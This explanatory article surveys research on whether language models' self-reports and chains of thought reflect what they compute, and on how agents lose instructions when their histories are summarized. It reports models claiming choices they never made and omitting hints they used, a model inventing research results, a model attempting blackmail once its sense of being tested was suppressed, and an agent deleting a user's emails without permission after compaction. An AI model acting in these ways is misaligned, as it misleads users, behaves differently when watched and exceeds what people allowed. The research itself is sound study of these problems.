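Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to choose a five-digit number and say how many digits of each guess were right. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number but contradicted its own replies. The first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that didn't fit most of its replies or said that it had forgotten the number. A model could record its choice in hidden reasoning text, but many systems discard that text between turns.

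Consistent replies would not prove that the host of a guessing game had chosen a number. In a simulation, a host with no number gave replies that always left at least one number possible. Its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with a host that had a fixed number. Kocakir and Ugurdag's solution is to have a separate program draw the number, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, and compute the replies. At the end, the player can check that the number never changed.

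### Reading hidden states without asking

If a question changes the state it asks about, it would help to read the earlier state directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that turns a single hidden state into a written description. It uses two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

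$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always produced $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. A separate analysis of its features confirmed that it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

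The method can also reveal concepts that the model doesn't mention. On 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, descriptions referred to being tested in more than 5% of conversations. On seven of these sets, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text. If asked directly whether a conversation was a test, the model could combine clues that it had not combined before, or answer dishonestly. The verbalizer receives only one hidden state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect it to have less opportunity to make new inferences.

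The descriptions still contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the topic were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighboring positions were more often true than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. Researchers can count such errors only in claims about the text, because they have no record of what the model was considering against which to check the other claims.

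For the first stage of the verbalizer's training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A verbalizer trained on these guesses may describe what a model would plausibly consider, whether or not the hidden state encodes it.

Changing a description and observing the effect is therefore more convincing than just reading it. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the descriptions indicated that the model was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the hidden state. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, at around 500 tokens of description per hidden state,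 so applying it to every position in a long document is impractical.

### Which self-reports the evidence supports

Models can sometimes predict their own behavior, which is some evidence of what they can report about themselves. According to Song and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same examples did, although the study did not control for how similar the models were. They failed on several properties of longer answers and had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. *Looking Inward* suggests that models may predict a short answer by computing it internally, which would not work for a long one.

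The best-supported self-reports are also about information available to the model when it answers. A model can reliably repeat a choice that is in its context, and when it names a concept represented in its hidden states, its answer depends on those states at that moment. A model's claim to have noticed something unusual in its hidden states is weaker evidence, since models miss most of the concepts that researchers inject and often misidentify the ones they detect. Little evidence supports trusting a model's account of how it computed an answer, or of a choice it never wrote down.

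A model asked how it first understood "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" would answer from states computed after it had read the whole sentence and the question. People often say they first take a noun like "the deer" as the object of the verb before it, so the model might say it did too, even if its states at "the deer" encoded something else.

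## Chain-of-thought accounts of what the input said

When a model writes a chain of thought about a text, it usually summarizes the text, identifies the parts that matter and judges whether the text is reliable. This account comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. But the model can also attend directly to the text while it answers, and its account may omit some of the information it uses. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

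### Removing articles from a forecaster's prompt

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested the faithfulness of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events. Its prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and usually five news articles. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer and the probability that this answer is right. The researchers removed one article at a time and measured three changes:

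- The change in the forecast is the difference in the stated probability, averaged over three runs.
- The change in the reasoning is how much further the new text departs from the original than reruns of the same prompt depart from one another, judged by shared words and character sequences.
- The internal change is the shift in a probe that predicts from the hidden states whether the answer will turn out to be right.

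Across 1,303 removals, the changes in the forecast and in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would in a rerun. The probe tracked the forecast much more closely, with a correlation of 0.565.

The two correlations aren't directly comparable. The one for the probe also covers 489 cases in which the researchers added a misleading article instead of removing a real one. In addition, the probe and the stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is right, whereas word overlap is a crude measure of an argument and barely changes when "likely" becomes "unlikely". The forecast measure also misses cases in which a model switches to a different answer with the same confidence.

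Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it can do. A shift in the probe doesn't show which article caused it or whether the reasoning mentions that article. To see the shift, one has to remove the article and rerun the model, and comparing the two forecasts already shows the article's influence.

### Why the reasoning may stay the same

In some of the 107 cases, the model may have settled on its forecast before it started to reason. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger version of the model an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. On the main test set, 67% of these answers matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence with and without reasoning correlated at 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. If the articles have largely determined the forecast by the end of the prompt, an article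 can affect the forecast without being mentioned in the reasoning.

A more innocent explanation is that some articles overlap. If two of them report that the hearing will be at Westminster Magistrates' Court, removing one leaves slightly less reason to be confident, but the reasoning for Westminster stays the same and is still accurate. Some of the shifts may also be chance, because an average of three runs can easily move by 5 points.

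The model much more often acknowledged the misleading articles that the researchers added. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of the 489 questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%. These figures don't contradict the 23%, because they come from a different test, in which another model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the article. A comparable test for the removals would check whether the model's reasoning had mentioned the article before it was removed.

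### Hints about the answer

An older method is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions using it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues examined cases where a hint had changed a reasoning model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

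Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate depended on the type of hint:

| Hint in favor of the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
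|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% |

Individual models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, with little relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, far above the 39% from 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean it has become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged was looser, and the model itself may have changed. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so ten-point differences between studies mean little.

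People who read only the final answer learn much less about the hints than people who read the reasoning. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their final answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, regardless of its content.

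### Noticing that the input is wrong

A model's account of a text may also leave out that something in it is false. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the intact ones with an AUC above 0.98, but the models' replies gave almost no sign of the error. When asked how confident they were, the models gave only two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about as often with one as with the other.

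It's less clear that the models recognized the error. A probe on the hidden states, averaged across the prompt, had an AUC of about 0.91 before any attention had taken place, so the numbers alone are almost enough to detect the corruption, for example because a result is ten times too large. A probe could also detect kinds of error that were missing from its training data, with an AUC of at least 0.91. It therefore wasn't just learning to detect each kind of error separately, but wrong results may still differ from right ones in some general way, such as being less round.

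The same probe could not predict whether the error would spoil the final answer (AUC 0.47 to 0.53). This is partly to be expected, because Goel and colleagues trained it to give every corrupted problem a high score, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the intact problems, which left few right answers to spoil. Goel and colleagues claim only that the models encode the corruption, not that they use it. When the model redid the corrupted step, the probe flagged corruption far less often, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly.

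*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an Anthropic safety test with a larger model and a more realistic input. Claude Opus 4.5 could search for whatever it was curious about, and it looked up recent interpretability research. The search tool returned fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude didn't mention these reports in its reply and instead described progress in interpretability that it had made up.

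At a position inside the fake results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison" among the words the model was most ready to write. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognized an attempt to manipulate it. The words are good evidence that the model encoded a suspicion. But the researchers report no intervention in this case, so it is a plausible guess that the suspicion caused the omission. The model was not justified in inventing other results, though ignoring the fake ones would have been defensible.

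The researchers did intervene in another test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the lens directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So a model's judgment that its input is artificial can affect what it does, and here the model usually wrote that judgment down.

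Probes aren't yet a reliable substitute for chain-of-thought accounts of the input. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), probes caught only about 40% of the harmful responses that followed harmless-looking reasoning, at a 5% false-positive rate.

### Answers that depend on the written steps

An incomplete chain of thought can still be good evidence about an answer that depends on it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models rely on their written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model must have used the step that contains it. Young reports that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

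In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning even for simple factual questions, which need no intermediate steps. Reasoning let models answer questions they almost never got right without it. When a model made up facts in its reasoning, its final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

Writing out a chain of thought may help because it lets the model use information that it has encoded but can't access directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts that a model didn't encode, far below the rate for encoded facts. The two rates should be closer if thinking worked mainly by giving the model more chances to guess.

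Those facts were in the models' weights, but similar evidence exists for text in the prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models answer less accurately when the input is long, even if they can recite the relevant passage from it. It proposes having the model recite the passage, then answer from a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. *ReContext* (2026) describes a related method that repeats relevant passages before the model answers. This method raised average accuracy across three models from 0.24 to 0.30.

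The benefit isn't universal. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and a Gemini 3 model combined two facts from texts of up to a million characters almost perfectly whether or not they had to cite their evidence, which left little room for improvement. Reasoning reduces the harm from placing a passage last, but reasoning models still struggled to use a map they had learned from a random walk.

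Another advantage of answering from a new prompt is that the model can no longer attend to the original text, so the recited passage is a complete account of what the answer can take from that text. The model may still add information from its weights.

### Summaries that replace the input

The same design is risky when the account is a summary that nobody checks. Language-model agents accumulate instructions, files and tool outputs, which eventually exceed the length of text a model can process. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that most popular agents then have a model summarize the history and continue from the summary alone. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI use this method, called compaction.

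*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why a later answer can't recover what the summary left out. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two histories with the same summary, $C(H_1)=C(H_2)$. For any later question $q$,

$$P(\text{answer}\mid C(H_1),q)=P(\text{answer}\mid C(H_2),q)$$

If Ana lent Ben the drill until Friday in one history and until Sunday in the other, and both summaries read "Ben has the drill", the model will give the same answers in both cases about when he has to return it. The hidden states that encoded the date no longer exist, so a better question or more reasoning can't recover it. The agent can only search for the original text, if someone has kept it.

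Summaries of long histories leave out a great deal. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize histories of different lengths. The average summary was 981 tokens for a 2,048-token history and 3,015 tokens, about 3% of the original, for a 98,304-token history. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. Summaries of the same long history also varied considerably from run to run, so what an agent retains depends partly on chance.

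Instructions about how to do a task are easily lost. In an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 sessions:

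| Restriction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost | 75 | 28 (37%) |

When the user repeated the restriction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the instruction is not the only cause. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

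In the larger test, compaction preserved an average of 17% of such restrictions in histories mostly around 100,000 tokens long. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 6.7% and 98% depending on the conditions. Some methods preserved about 90% in histories of 10,000 tokens. Extracting the restrictions separately and attaching them to the summary preserved more than 90% even in the long histories.

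Summaries also add unsupported information. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) checked 26,881 entries in summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna during tasks that involve several apps. Up to 17.9% of all entries, and up to 67.7% of those listing work still to be done, had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. In one task, a user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending "the comma-separated movie list" as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

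Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in the summary, and 25 of these entries had no support in the tool outputs or contradicted them. Some of these runs might have failed anyway. On a separate set of test tasks, the agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% of the time with summaries, so many failures occur even without a summary. Deleting the unsupported entries made the agent succeed more consistently across repeated runs.

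Models can answer more accurately from a summary than from the original text. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two models were about 10 points more accurate with summaries than with the full history on the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark. But those histories averaged only about 1,000 tokens, and the summaries were a third to more than half as long, so they could keep far more of the original than a summary of a 100,000-token history can.

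### Checks that users can make

Users can't inspect the hidden states of most commercial models, but they can use the method of Sarfati and colleagues. To find out whether an answer about a contract depends on a particular clause:

1. Ask the question about the full contract several times, each time in a new conversation, and note how much the answers vary.
2. Delete the clause, along with any passage that repeats it, and ask the same question equally often.
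3. If the answers now differ by more than they varied before, the clause matters.
4. Check whether the original reasoning mentioned it.

New conversations are necessary because the model can otherwise still attend to the deleted clause and its own earlier answer. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the clause or inferred the same thing from the rest of the contract.

Changing a passage is often more informative than deleting it. If a lease requires 30 days' notice, we can change this to 45 and ask for the latest date a tenant can give notice. A model that uses the clause should give a date 15 days earlier than before. If the date stays the same, the model has probably relied on what leases usually say. Hints can be tested the same way. A user who has mentioned a preferred answer can ask again without mentioning it, or state the opposite preference.

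Another check is to ask the model for the exact passages that support its answer, confirm that they are in the document, and put only those passages and the question into a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the passages are enough to support it. This doesn't prove that the model relied on them the first time, but for most purposes it's more useful to know that the text supports the answer.

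If an agent condenses its history and the software shows the summary, it makes sense to compare that summary, especially its list of next steps, with the original instructions. Users can also keep important restrictions in a separate file and repeat them after each compaction. Since the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even after such a reminder, it's safer not to give an agent permission to delete anything until the user has approved the list.
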